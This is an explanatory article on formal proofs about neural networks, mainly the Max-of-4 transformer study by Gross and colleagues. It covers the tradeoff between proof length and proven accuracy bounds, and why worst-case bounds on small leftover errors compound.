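# Relaxing worst-case guarantees to shorten proofs about neural networks

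## What is a proof about a neural network's behaviour, and how is its length measured?

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as intended. Unlike the usual practice of testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every case in a stated set, including cases nobody thought of. This makes proofs attractive wherever rare failures matter. But a network has anywhere from thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, nobody fully understands what most of them do, and a proof has to allow for the worst that the poorly understood ones could do together. As a result, the proof tends to be too long to check or too weak to be useful. Several research groups are looking at weaker guarantees that need shorter proofs. To compare their proposals, we need a definition of such a proof and a way to measure its length.

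A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes them through a series of layers and returns another list. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The units' output values, called activations, vary with the input.

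*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) works through a network small enough to check by hand. Its first unit subtracts one input from the other and applies ReLU, so the inputs 2 and 1 give 1. Two further units multiply that by −2 and by 1, which after ReLU leaves 0 and 1, and the output is 0 plus twice 1, or 2. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays above −1 whenever both inputs lie between 1 and 2. Testing cannot settle this because there are infinitely many such inputs. But ReLU never returns a negative number, and both weights leading into the output are positive, so the output cannot be negative. This proof is complete, and it is short because it uses only these two facts about the network.

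Trained networks do not come with such facts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for them by reverse-engineering a network into parts that a person can understand, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe it in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A typical result is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that the researchers hypothesize drives some behaviour. The parts outside the circuit still affect the output, which causes much of the difficulty with proofs.

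### One input's surroundings, or all inputs

Most verification work concerns local robustness. A network that correctly classifies a photograph as a stop sign, for example, is locally robust at that photograph if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of it. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that network designers rarely care about the region around just one input and would ideally like to know about all the relevant regions.

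Recent work on language models has the same restriction. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) starts from a single sentence and builds a region around it that contains every version made by swapping in synonyms. It then proves a bound on how far an interpretable replacement for one piece of the model can deviate from the original piece anywhere in such a region. Because current verifiers do not scale to the full model, the paper does this separately at each layer, estimating a new region each time.

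Some properties cover much more than the neighbourhood of a single input. The standard benchmark ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, comes with ten properties that cover whole ranges of sensor readings (*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, 2025). Another property, global robustness, compares two runs of the network and requires their answers to agree whenever their inputs are close together, wherever those inputs lie. It is much harder to prove than a local property. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), local verifiers scale to networks with thousands of neurons, while existing verifiers for global robustness had scaled only to tens.

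Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use "global" in another sense in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which most of the later discussion builds on. They want to prove how well a network performs over an entire distribution of inputs, which doesn't involve comparing pairs of nearby inputs.

### The theorem

Their theorems all have one form:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

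Here t is an input, l is the correct answer for it, and M(t) is the network's output. The function f scores the output against the correct answer. D is the distribution from which inputs and answers come, E is the average over D, and b is the number that the proof establishes. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the network's accuracy and b is a lower bound on it. The same form of theorem works for other scores.

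The running example is the Max-of-4 model, a very small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer and a single attention head, the component that determines how much each input position contributes to the output. D is uniform over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

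A proof of such a theorem consists of a computation, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. C takes the network's weights and returns a number. Q proves that, for any weights that fit the architecture, this number is no higher than the true average score. Running C on the weights of the network being studied gives the lower bound b. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that in practice C is a function in ordinary machine-learning code and Q is worked out with pen and paper, though a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a mathematical argument) could handle both.

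Q must hold for any weights whatsoever. Gross and colleagues designed their computations around what they had learned about how these models find the maximum, but Q may not assume that a given model works that way. If a model uses some other mechanism, C must return a low bound rather than a false one. A mistaken explanation therefore makes the bound weaker but not invalid. Because Q covers any weights, the same Q also serves all 151 models, and only the run of C has to be repeated.

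One gap remains in these proofs because Q concerns exact real numbers, while C runs on a computer that rounds. Gross and colleagues describe what a proof covering the rounding would need and expect existing methods to provide it, but they leave this to future work.

### Length is the cost of checking

Strictly, the whole proof consists of Q and a record of every step in the run of C. Q is a few pages of mathematics. Even the Max-of-4 model has 8,320 weights, and networks of practical interest have billions, so for those networks the record is far longer than Q. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the length of the proof by the amount of computation needed to run C. They report this as a count of arithmetic operations and as a growth rate, meaning how quickly the count rises with the size of the model and of the input. They allow any proof system in which checking time is proportional to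 length, so "short" and "quick to check" mean the same thing.

A proof's length does not include the effort of finding it, such as months spent studying the network or the training of any auxiliary model that helps. For example, some of the proofs use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler pieces, and Gross and colleagues count only the work of verifying that the pieces are of the right kind and multiply back to the original matrix.

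The gap between finding a proof and checking it also appears in older verification work. If a network violates a property, a single bad input is enough to show it, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. If no bad input exists, there is usually no evidence that short. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Isac and colleagues' verifier splits the problem according to whether particular ReLU units are on or off, and the resulting tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Because verifiers are complicated programs that may have bugs, some also output a proof for a small separate checker, and these proofs tend to be enormous. Isac and colleagues removed steps that the conclusion did not need, which cut average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%,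 though the verifier itself took 7% to 20% longer.

The length of a proof doesn't include the time spent finding it. Gross uses this convention because, as he told Filan, he came to see proofs mainly as a measure of how good an explanation of a network is, and as a target for automated interpretability. A powerful system that searches for explanations could produce something that merely looks convincing. If it has to deliver a proof, people can grade the result by its length and the bound it proves, however long the search took. For certifying a particular product next month, though, a short proof that nobody can find is worth little.

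### The two extremes and the line between them

The shortest proof is empty and establishes only the bound b = 0, which holds for every network and takes no computation because accuracy cannot be below 0%. A bound like this is called vacuous because it gives no information about the network.

The brute-force proof, at the other end, runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. Here b equals the true accuracy, and Q is trivial because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. But the computation grows quickly, because each additional number in the input multiplies the count of sequences by 64. According to Gross, the whole run takes about a minute for four numbers. For twenty, Gross and colleagues estimate 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

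Gross and colleagues place a proof between these extremes by dividing b by the true accuracy. This ratio, the bound tightness, is 0 for the empty proof and 1 for brute force.

Proving an intermediate bound requires no understanding of the model. For the Max-of-4 model, a proof can run the model on 8,388,608 sequences it gets right and count every other sequence as wrong. This proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation of brute force. The bound is certain because it doesn't extrapolate from a sample. Choosing only sequences the model gets right is legitimate, since the search for them is part of finding the proof. Checking more of these sequences raises the bound linearly until it reaches the true accuracy.

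This line serves as a baseline because a proof above it gets more certainty per operation than case-by-case checking can, so it must exploit some regularity in how the network treats different inputs. Gross and colleagues found many such proofs for the Max-of-4 model. Fewer results exist for language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross co-wrote, gives a method for turning a crosscoder, an automatically trained description of a network's activations across many layers, into a proof. On a small story-writing model, the method gives informative bounds within a single layer of a certain type, but the error terms for the whole model are so large that the bound is vacuous.

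### Three senses of "worst case"

Relaxing the worst case can mean any of three things, and a guarantee can be strict in one respect and lenient in another.

Guarantees differ in which inputs they cover. Local robustness is a worst-case guarantee over inputs, so a single exception within the distance ε makes it false. A lower bound on accuracy is an average-case guarantee. If someone proves that the Max-of-4 model is at least 95% accurate on uniformly drawn sequences, the model may still fail on up to about 839,000 of the possible sequences, and the theorem does not identify which.

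An explanation of a network always leaves a remainder, typically many small numbers that seem to do nothing. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the remainder with zeros, averages or values from other inputs and checking whether the behaviour survives. This gives evidence but not proof, because the real remainder might do something the replacement does not. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, in which the remainder takes whichever values harm performance most. A bound that holds under those values is certain. However, the proof may have to treat a thousand small terms that nearly cancel in reality as if they all reduced performance.

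In an ordinary proof, the conclusion holds if every step is valid. A randomised check would inspect only a random selection of the steps or numbers involved, and would accept a false claim with some small probability. This probability comes from the checker's random choices, so the guarantee is probabilistic even though the weights are fixed and the inputs can be anything.

Hadad and colleagues define the first two separately. For input robustness, they fix the values of the parts outside a circuit and require the circuit to agree with the full network on every input in a region. For patching robustness, they take the inputs from a fixed list and require the circuit to agree with the network for every set of values that the outside parts could take across a region. Either property can hold without the other having been established.

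By this classification, the theorem of Gross and colleagues is about an average over inputs, under the uniform distribution. The proof assumes the worst case only for how the unexplained parts combine, and the check allows no error. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the computation as returning a worst-case bound on the model's performance over a distribution, which is accurate but easy to misread as a guarantee about the worst input.

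The proofs do use a worst case over inputs in one step. To avoid running the model on every sequence, Gross and colleagues sort the sequences into groups, bound the model's performance on the worst sequence in each group, and average these bounds using the weights given by D. Gross told Filan that this makes it easy to change the question afterwards. One can keep the same proof strategy while weighting a dangerous group heavily or asking whether any failure exists, although the bound may become much worse.

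Moving from "every input" to "the average input" does not help these proofs, because their theorem is already about the average. Averaging also does not make the bounds on the unexplained parts less pessimistic, because someone who has not worked out how those parts combine on a single input does not know how they combine on average either.

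## How much accuracy does a shorter proof give up?

To measure this tradeoff for the Max-of-4 model, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, ran each on all 151 trained copies, and recorded how many operations it took and what accuracy it proved. Brute force proves the full 99.92% in about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof about four million times shorter still proves 95.3%. Shortening that proof by another factor of 16 lowers the best bound to about 70%, and the most compressed strategies prove only around 30%. Each shortening relies on some fact about how the model works, so the model needs explaining first.

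### How the model finds the maximum

The model turns each of the four numbers, or tokens, into a list of 32 values and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the attention head scores each of the four positions, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the positions contribute. The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates the scores, so the difference between two scores determines the ratio between their weights. The model then computes a number called a logit for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

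Because the model has only one layer, this arithmetic splits exactly into three parts. The QK circuit sets the attention scores. The OV circuit determines how attending to a token changes the logits. The direct path carries the last token to the output without passing through the attention head. These parts reduce to an attention table, a copying table and a direct-path table, each with 64 rows and 64 columns. Two much smaller tables hold the effects of position.

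In the trained models, the attention score hardly depends on the last token. It rises by 1.24 on average when the token attended to increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. With the input 12, 40, 39, 5, the 40 would get about 77% of the attention, the 39 about 23%, and the other two almost none.

The model attends to the largest of the four numbers and copies it. Attending to a token mostly raises that token's own logit, with the other logits about 22 points lower on average. This copying becomes unreliable for tokens below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

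Position and the direct path contribute little. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof still has to bound the effect position could have, even though an interpretability researcher would normally call position unimportant based on this result.

### Checking triples of tokens

The model was trained on 384,000 randomly drawn sequences, less than 2.5% of those the brute-force proof checks, so nearly all the inputs that proof covers were not in the training data.

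The cubic proof considers only sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest token, the last token, and one other that fills the remaining positions. The number of these sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while the number of all possible sequences grows with its fourth power.

To see why these sequences are enough, fix the largest token and the last token, and leave two positions open. Suppose the model is right when both positions hold A and also when both hold B. We want to know whether it is right with one A and one B. Take any wrong answer and ask how far the attention head puts it ahead of the right one. Because attention takes a weighted average, this lead is a fraction: a sum of weighted contributions divided by a sum of weights. Call it N₁/D₁ for the sequence with two As and N₂/D₂ for the sequence with two Bs. If we ignore position for a moment, the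 lead in the mixed sequence is

(N₁ + N₂) / (D₁ + D₂),

which always lies between the other two fractions. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases because the last token is the same. So if the wrong answer trails in both of the simple sequences, it also trails in the mixed one.

The cubic proof works because it keeps the real attention scores and simplifies only which tokens appear together. A cruder version of the argument would assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful token, since a weighted average can't be worse than its worst term. This is valid, but it proves an accuracy of only 0%, because a model that doesn't attend to the largest number can't output it.

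For position, it does use the cruder method. It tries only two token orders, one with the largest token where position attracts the least attention and one with it where position attracts the most. For the separate effect of position on the logits, it assumes that the most harmful position receives all the attention, which doesn't happen on any actual input.

This is the pessimal ablation described earlier, applied to one small part of the model. It shortens the proof, which no longer needs to work out what the part does on each input. How much accuracy the proof gives up depends on how much harm the part could do, and position could do very little.

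The last step is to count the sequences the proof covers. Suppose the largest token is 50, the last is 20, and of the other three positions, one holds 50 and two hold tokens below 50. If the model passes the check for 45 of the 50 candidates for each of those two positions, the proof counts every sequence built from those 45 as correct, which is 3 × 45² = 6,075 out of 3 × 50² = 7,500. Failing on 10% of the candidates therefore removes 19% of the sequences, including many that the model may get right.

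The cubic proof takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. With the same number of operations, checking sequences one at a time would prove an accuracy below 0.01%.

### Checking only pairs

A proof that runs in less than cubic time can't loop over combinations of three tokens. Gross and colleagues avoided this loop by grouping tokens and by bounding parts of the model separately.

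The grouping relies on how steeply attention rises with token size. In the most closely studied model, attending to the largest token typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while attending fully to some other token could typically add about 43 points to the worst wrong answer. A token only 1 below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum and could add about 13 points, which exceeds the lead. That falls to about 1.1 points for a token 3 below the maximum and 0.3 for one 4 below. Beyond some gap, it no longer matters which smaller token is present, so the proof can assume the worst one for the whole group.

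The shorter proof counts sequences with another token inside the gap as failures, and these make up about 6.9% of all sequences for that model. Finding suitable gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the shorter proof only has to store the table of gaps and check that they work.

Bounding parts separately causes a more serious loss. The direct path depends on the last token and the copying table depends on the largest token, so adding their effects for every pair of tokens and every wrong answer would again take cubic time. The proof can instead find the direct path's worst effect over all last tokens and add it to the copying table. But the worst cases for different parts may require different inputs, and then the bound allows for a combination that cannot occur.

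Gross and colleagues recover much of this loss with what they call the "mean+diff trick". Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, f and g. The first depends on x and y, the second on y and z, and the proof may go through only two variables at a time. Take these values:

| | f when x = 1 | f when x = 2 | g when z = 1 | g when z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 12 | −5 | −4 |
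| y = 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The smallest possible lead is 5 (10 − 5 when y = 1 and 0 + 5 when y = 2), so the right answer always wins. But if we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 and −5, which come from different values of y. Their sum is −5, so the proof has to count the case as a failure.

We first move the part of f that depends only on y into g. For each y, the average of f over x is 11 or 2. Adding these averages to g gives a minimum of 11 − 5 = 6. The rest of f is its difference from its average, which is at least −2. The new bound is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, which is slightly below the true minimum of 5 but still positive. We never had to consider x, y and z together to get it.

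With 64 values per variable, this replaces 262,144 combinations with a few thousand. It works well when f varies a lot with y and little with x, and interpretability research can show which parts of a model behave that way. If f does not behave that way, the bound may be worse than without the trick.

On the Max-of-4 models, the sub-cubic proof without the trick establishes 34.9%. With it, the same proof establishes 70.2%, at nearly the same length.

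### Compressing the tables

The sub-cubic proof still computes the attention, copying and direct-path tables in full, which means multiplying matrices. The remaining strategies try to avoid this for the attention and direct-path tables.

The attention table is a good candidate because it nearly follows a single pattern, in which each entry is one factor for the last token multiplied by one factor for the token attended to. A singular value decomposition measures how strong each pattern in a table is. Here the strongest has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13. A proof can compute the strongest pattern exactly and only bound the rest.

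The accuracy the proof can establish depends heavily on how it bounds the rest. A standard bound based on singular values alone gives 28.4%. Gross and colleagues improved on this by bounding only the differences within each row of the table, since adding the same amount to every attention score changes nothing. Their "max row-diff trick" bounds these differences in a product of two matrices. It multiplies the absolute value of each entry in a row of the first matrix by the largest difference within the matching row of the second, then adds up the results. This raises the proven accuracy to 67.5%. The improvement is larger for the direct path, where a bound based on singular values alone gives about 0.0003%, or some 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, and the better method gives 63.3%.

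The most compressed strategies, called quadratic, do not multiply out even the leftover attention matrices. Their worst-case bounds on the leftovers grow with every matrix in the product, and the proved accuracy falls to around 30%.

The table below gives the main results from Gross and colleagues. Operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two, and each bound is an average across the 151 models, shown with its standard deviation.

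| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 ± 0.033 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 ± 0.080 |
| Compressed attention table | 2²² | 0.675 ± 0.035 |
| Compressed direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 ± 0.062 |
| Both compressed | 2²¹ | 0.610 ± 0.060 |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 ± 0.037 |
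| Quadratic attention and compressed direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 ± 0.036 |

The full set of 102 proofs consists of brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The sub-cubic variants combine ten ways of bounding the attention leftovers with five ways of handling the direct path, each with or without mean+diff.

From the sub-cubic row down, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70% to 28%, but for this model the proofs get hardly any shorter. All of them still multiply out the copying table, and this step determines their overall length. The compressed strategies do make the other parts of the proof grow more slowly with model size. Gross and colleagues could not find a short way to bound the copying table. They suspect this is partly because they do not understand how the model copies 64 different tokens through a list of only 32 values.

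### Longer inputs

The savings grow quickly as the input gets longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, most of them to find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers, and applied the same proof strategies to them.

| Numbers in the input | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
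| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 2²² | 0.705 |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 2²³ | 0.674 |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 2²⁴ | 0.561 |

For twenty numbers, brute force is infeasible, but the cubic proof takes under two minutes. It is only 16 times as long as the cubic proof for four numbers, although there are 2⁹⁶ times as many possible sequences. The true accuracy of these larger models is known only from sampling, which gives about 99.5% for twenty numbers, but the lower bounds do not rely on that sample.

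A larger vocabulary costs somewhat more accuracy. With ten numbers between 0 and 127, the cubic bound is 88.2% and the sub-cubic bound 62.2%.

The study's clearest success is with long inputs. Knowing that the model relies on one important token makes an otherwise impossible proof easy, and the accuracy bound drops by about 11 points. The study doesn't show how well the method works on more complicated models, because the models it tested all use the same simple mechanism.

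### Does better understanding give better bounds?

Gross and colleagues wanted to test whether short proofs depend on understanding the model, so they measured how much understanding a proof uses. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. A lower count means the proof uses more understanding of the model.

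The count for brute force includes 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the three large tables and the two small position tables, or roughly 2¹⁴ numbers. The shorter proofs need about 2¹² or 2¹³.

Gross and colleagues call the link between short proofs and low counts suggestive, which seems right. Most of the drop in counts comes from the single step away from brute force. Among the sub-cubic proofs, counts don't consistently fall as proofs get shorter. Compressing the attention table alone gives 2¹², while compressing the direct path as well gives 2¹³.

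A separate test keeps proof length constant by applying the same proof strategy to different models. The strategies with a compressed attention table treat that table as a single pattern, which fits some of the 151 models better than others. Gross and colleagues measured the fit by dividing the strength of the first pattern by that of the second, a ratio that averages 620. Models with a better fit had tighter bounds.

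The trend was clearest for the strategy that uses only singular values. An increase of 250 in the ratio was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in bound tightness, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. On longer inputs and the larger vocabulary, it accounted for 22% to 42%. So a more faithful explanation does help, though most of the variation usually has other causes.

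If we pool all the strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding have *weaker* bounds. Gross posed this reversal as a puzzle in the 2024 Topos Institute talk *Compact Proofs*. It is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

The reversal happens because Gross and colleagues used their understanding to shorten proofs. Someone who knows that attention follows the size of the token can avoid computing the whole attention table. But the real table departs slightly from that description, and the proof has to assume the departures do as much harm as possible. At a given length, understanding helps a lot, as when mean+diff doubles the sub-cubic bound, but it doesn't recover all the accuracy lost by shortening the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore judges an explanation by whether it improves the best available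 combinations of length and tightness, which is fairer than looking at the bound alone.

Researchers disagree about what the weak bounds imply for larger models. Gross and colleagues see them as a sign of gaps in current understanding and expect better interpretability tools to improve the bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks because it requires a worst-case bound on every incidental interaction between parts. ARC also points out that, for the same model, a heuristic estimate that approximates the error terms comes much closer to the true accuracy.

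The Max-of-4 results fit both views. The failure to compress the copying table seems to come from a gap in understanding that someone may well fill. The attention table is harder to explain this way, because its main pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next, yet the quadratic proofs still lose more than half of the accuracy.

Short proofs can also teach us about a model, but they reveal only the facts needed to shorten them. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely affects the bound, so the direct path hardly depends on the last token. The attention score also rises almost linearly with token size, which is easy to see in a plot, but none of the proofs needed this fact. Gross and colleagues conclude that an automated search for short proofs could not be expected to discover it. This is a limitation of using proof length as the target for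 automated interpretability.

### What the toy model leaves out

Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting they could because formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software. Their models have one layer and do a single task with an obvious right answer. The models have no MLP layers (the blocks of ReLU-like units that hold much of a normal transformer's weights) and no layer normalisation (which rescales activations between steps).

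The proofs depend on these omissions. The exact split into three parts works because nothing after the attention head applies a nonlinear function to its output or rescales it. The argument about mixed sequences also works only if the logits are a weighted average. With an MLP layer after the attention head, the model could be right on two simple sequences and wrong on their mixture, so the cubic proof would not apply without changes.

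Later work has produced informative bounds for somewhat harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites proofs for transformers that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and for models of more general group operations, where more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People had to write all these proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the main bottleneck for applying the method to larger models.

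## Why do worst-case bounds on small errors become useless?

Suppose an explanation of a network leaves out 10,000 small terms that the network adds together, each equal to either 0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of terms, so here it is about 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. The chance that the total reaches 1 in either direction is below 10⁻²¹. But a proof that doesn't use the signs has to cover the case where they are all the same, so its bound on the total is 10.

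The weights of a trained network are fixed, so one could add up the 10,000 terms to get the exact total. But a large network may have too many terms to add, or their values may depend on the input, which would require a new sum for every input. A short proof then has to use something easier to compute, such as the size of the largest term. The resulting bound is 100 times the typical total for 10,000 terms, and 1,000 times for a million terms.

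Gross and colleagues define "structureless errors" as small leftover terms in a network's weights that show no pattern a proof could use. These errors compound from one part of a network to the next, which they consider a key obstacle to short proofs. They measured this compounding in the Max-of-4 model.

### Losing the link between quantities

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval propagation. It starts with lower and upper limits for every input, uses them to compute limits for every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, and the limits are always valid. But it treats the units in a layer as if each could take any value in its interval regardless of the others.

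Take two inputs x and y, each between −1 and 1, and leave out the ReLUs for now. The first layer computes the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, which both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which are just x and y again, so both outputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives −2 to 2 instead, because it allows s and d to both be 2. But s is 2 only if both inputs are 1, and then d is 0.

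The interval is now twice as wide as it should be, and each repetition of the two layers doubles its width again. After 20 layers, the network still returns its inputs unchanged, but the computed interval runs from −1,024 to 1,024.

The mean+diff trick repairs a loss of the same kind. Gross and colleagues point out that without the trick the loss has no limit.

Modern verifiers do better than plain intervals. The leading tools in the 2026 contest for neural-network verifiers used linear bound propagation, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This method bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of by fixed numbers. In the example above, the functions for s and d cancel correctly, so the final range is exact.

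But ReLU brings the problem back. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.1). Their difference is never more than 0.1. Interval propagation bounds it by 1, and the best linear bounds on the two units reduce this only to 0.55, because a straight line can't match the bend in a ReLU. A verifier can recover the exact bound by splitting each unit into "on" and "off" cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

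### The leftover attention term

The Max-of-4 model computes its attention table by multiplying four matrices: the embedding of the last token, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the token attended to. Each entry of the table is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 products of four weights, one from each matrix. If the signs were random and the weights similar in size, the sum would typically be about 181 times as large as a single product, but a bound that ignores signs has to allow for a sum 32,768 times as large.

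To keep this loss small, Gross and colleagues first removed as much structure as they could. They split two simple patterns off each embedding matrix and one off each of the query and key matrices. Multiplying out the result gives 36 terms, 35 of which are simple enough to compute exactly. The last term is the product of the four leftover matrices, which look like noise.

In the model they studied most closely, this leftover term is small. Only differences within a row of the attention table matter, and the leftover changes these by less than 1.85. Raising the attended token by 1 adds about 7, roughly four times as much. By the usual standards of interpretability, the leftover does nothing useful. Gross told Filan that he thought the model performed slightly better with only the table's main pattern left in.

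A proof still has to show that the leftover is small. The table compares how well several methods do this, where v is the vocabulary size (64) and d is the model width (32). The last column shows how the computation needed for each check grows.

| How the proof bounds the leftover | Bound | In steps between numbers | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 | v²d |
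| Max row-diff on the last multiplication only | 5.67 | 0.8 | vd² |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 | vd² |
| Largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 6 | vd² |
| Max row-diff at every multiplication | 97 | 14 | vd |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | 390 | vd |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four leftover matrices these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so together the matrices can stretch a vector by at most the product of these values, about 30. A standard conversion to differences within a row multiplies this by √2, giving 43. The bound is tight only if each matrix maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. In the trained model these directions don't line up, and the largest singular value of the product of the four matrices is only 7.6.

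The Frobenius norm takes less computation because it only requires squaring the entries, adding them and taking the square root. It is never smaller than the largest singular value, and it is much larger for matrices without a dominant pattern. Here it is two to three times too large for each matrix, which compounds to a factor of more than 60 over four matrices. The Frobenius norm of the finished product gives a bound of 17, so the looseness comes from bounding the matrices separately.

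The max row-diff trick gives the best of the low-compute bounds when the proof multiplies out three of the matrices and applies the trick only to the final multiplication. This bound is 5.67 if the proof first removes the two strongest patterns from each matrix, and 7.94 if it doesn't. The version that takes the least compute, which Gross and colleagues call recursive, replaces the weights with their absolute values at each multiplication. This prevents any cancellation, and the bound rises to 97.

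That form uses each weight only a few times, which is about the least computation a proof about the whole model can require. The saving hardly matters for a model this small, whose four matrices contain 6,144 numbers and take about 262,000 multiplications to multiply out. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, as in a large language model, multiplying out the matrices takes tens of thousands of times as many operations as reading each weight once.

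The accuracy bound falls sharply as a result. With the direct path also compressed, the proof establishes that this model's accuracy is at least 63.5% using the error bound of 5.67, but only 29.3% using the error bound of 97. A rough calculation shows why. An error of 97 is equivalent to 14 steps, so the proof cannot rule out that a token 13 below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum. If the proof excludes every sequence that contains a smaller token within that distance of the largest, only about 40% of sequences remain, before any other losses. The model also gets nearly all of the excluded sequences right.

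### Why non-linear layers make this worse

When Filan asked what was wrong with multiplying the matrices out, Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even in a large network. The exact answer takes v²d operations, and one computation covers every input. This is possible only because there is no non-linear operation between the four matrices.

With a layer of ReLU units between the matrices, their product depends on which units the input turns on. A unit that is off removes its row and column from the multiplication. If we can't tell in advance whether each of 100 units is on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible products, each with its own leftover term. Small errors can also switch a unit that was close to zero, which changes the product again. Gross agreed with Filan that the work is then basically equivalent to running the network on every input. He describes the non-linear parts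 of a network as apparently the hardest to compress.

Proofs based on crosscoders run into a similar problem. The crosscoder's description is a sum of features, of which perhaps 100 are active on a given input. To avoid running the network on every input, a proof can run it on each feature separately and then bound how much the features interfere with each other. Checking every pair takes a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of features. Treating every active feature as if it were the strongest one present would make the growth linear. But then, Gross told Filan, each feature comes with 99 error terms, each as large as if it came from the strongest feature.

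### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

Proving that a pattern exists takes only one example, but proving that no harmful pattern exists requires ruling out every one that could matter. In ARC's example from a vision network, one curve detector feeds into a later one, and the weights between them suggest that the first activates the second. A proof would also have to show that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the effect. Interpretability researchers reasonably assume that there is none unless somebody finds one, but a proof can't rely on that assumption.

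The same difficulty appears in mathematics. A number is normal in base 10 if every string of k digits appears in it with a long-run frequency of 10⁻ᵏ, as it would if the digits were random. The digits of π have passed every statistical test of normality, but no proof that π is normal was known as of August 2026, according to *Can π generate itself?* (2026), which analyses 314 trillion digits of π.

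Yet almost all real numbers are normal, by a theorem of Émile Borel that *Asymptotic mean of digits of the Qₛ-representation of the fractional part* (2026) discusses. Mathematicians can also construct normal numbers, for example by writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in a row after the decimal point. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) contrasts these artificial numbers with naturally occurring constants such as π and e, whose normality is a major open problem. So a property can be easy to prove for a typical object, or for one built to have it, and very hard to prove for a particular object that arose in some other way, such as a trained network. Theorems about random matrices describe how errors usually combine, but they don't prove that the errors in a given set of weights combine that way.

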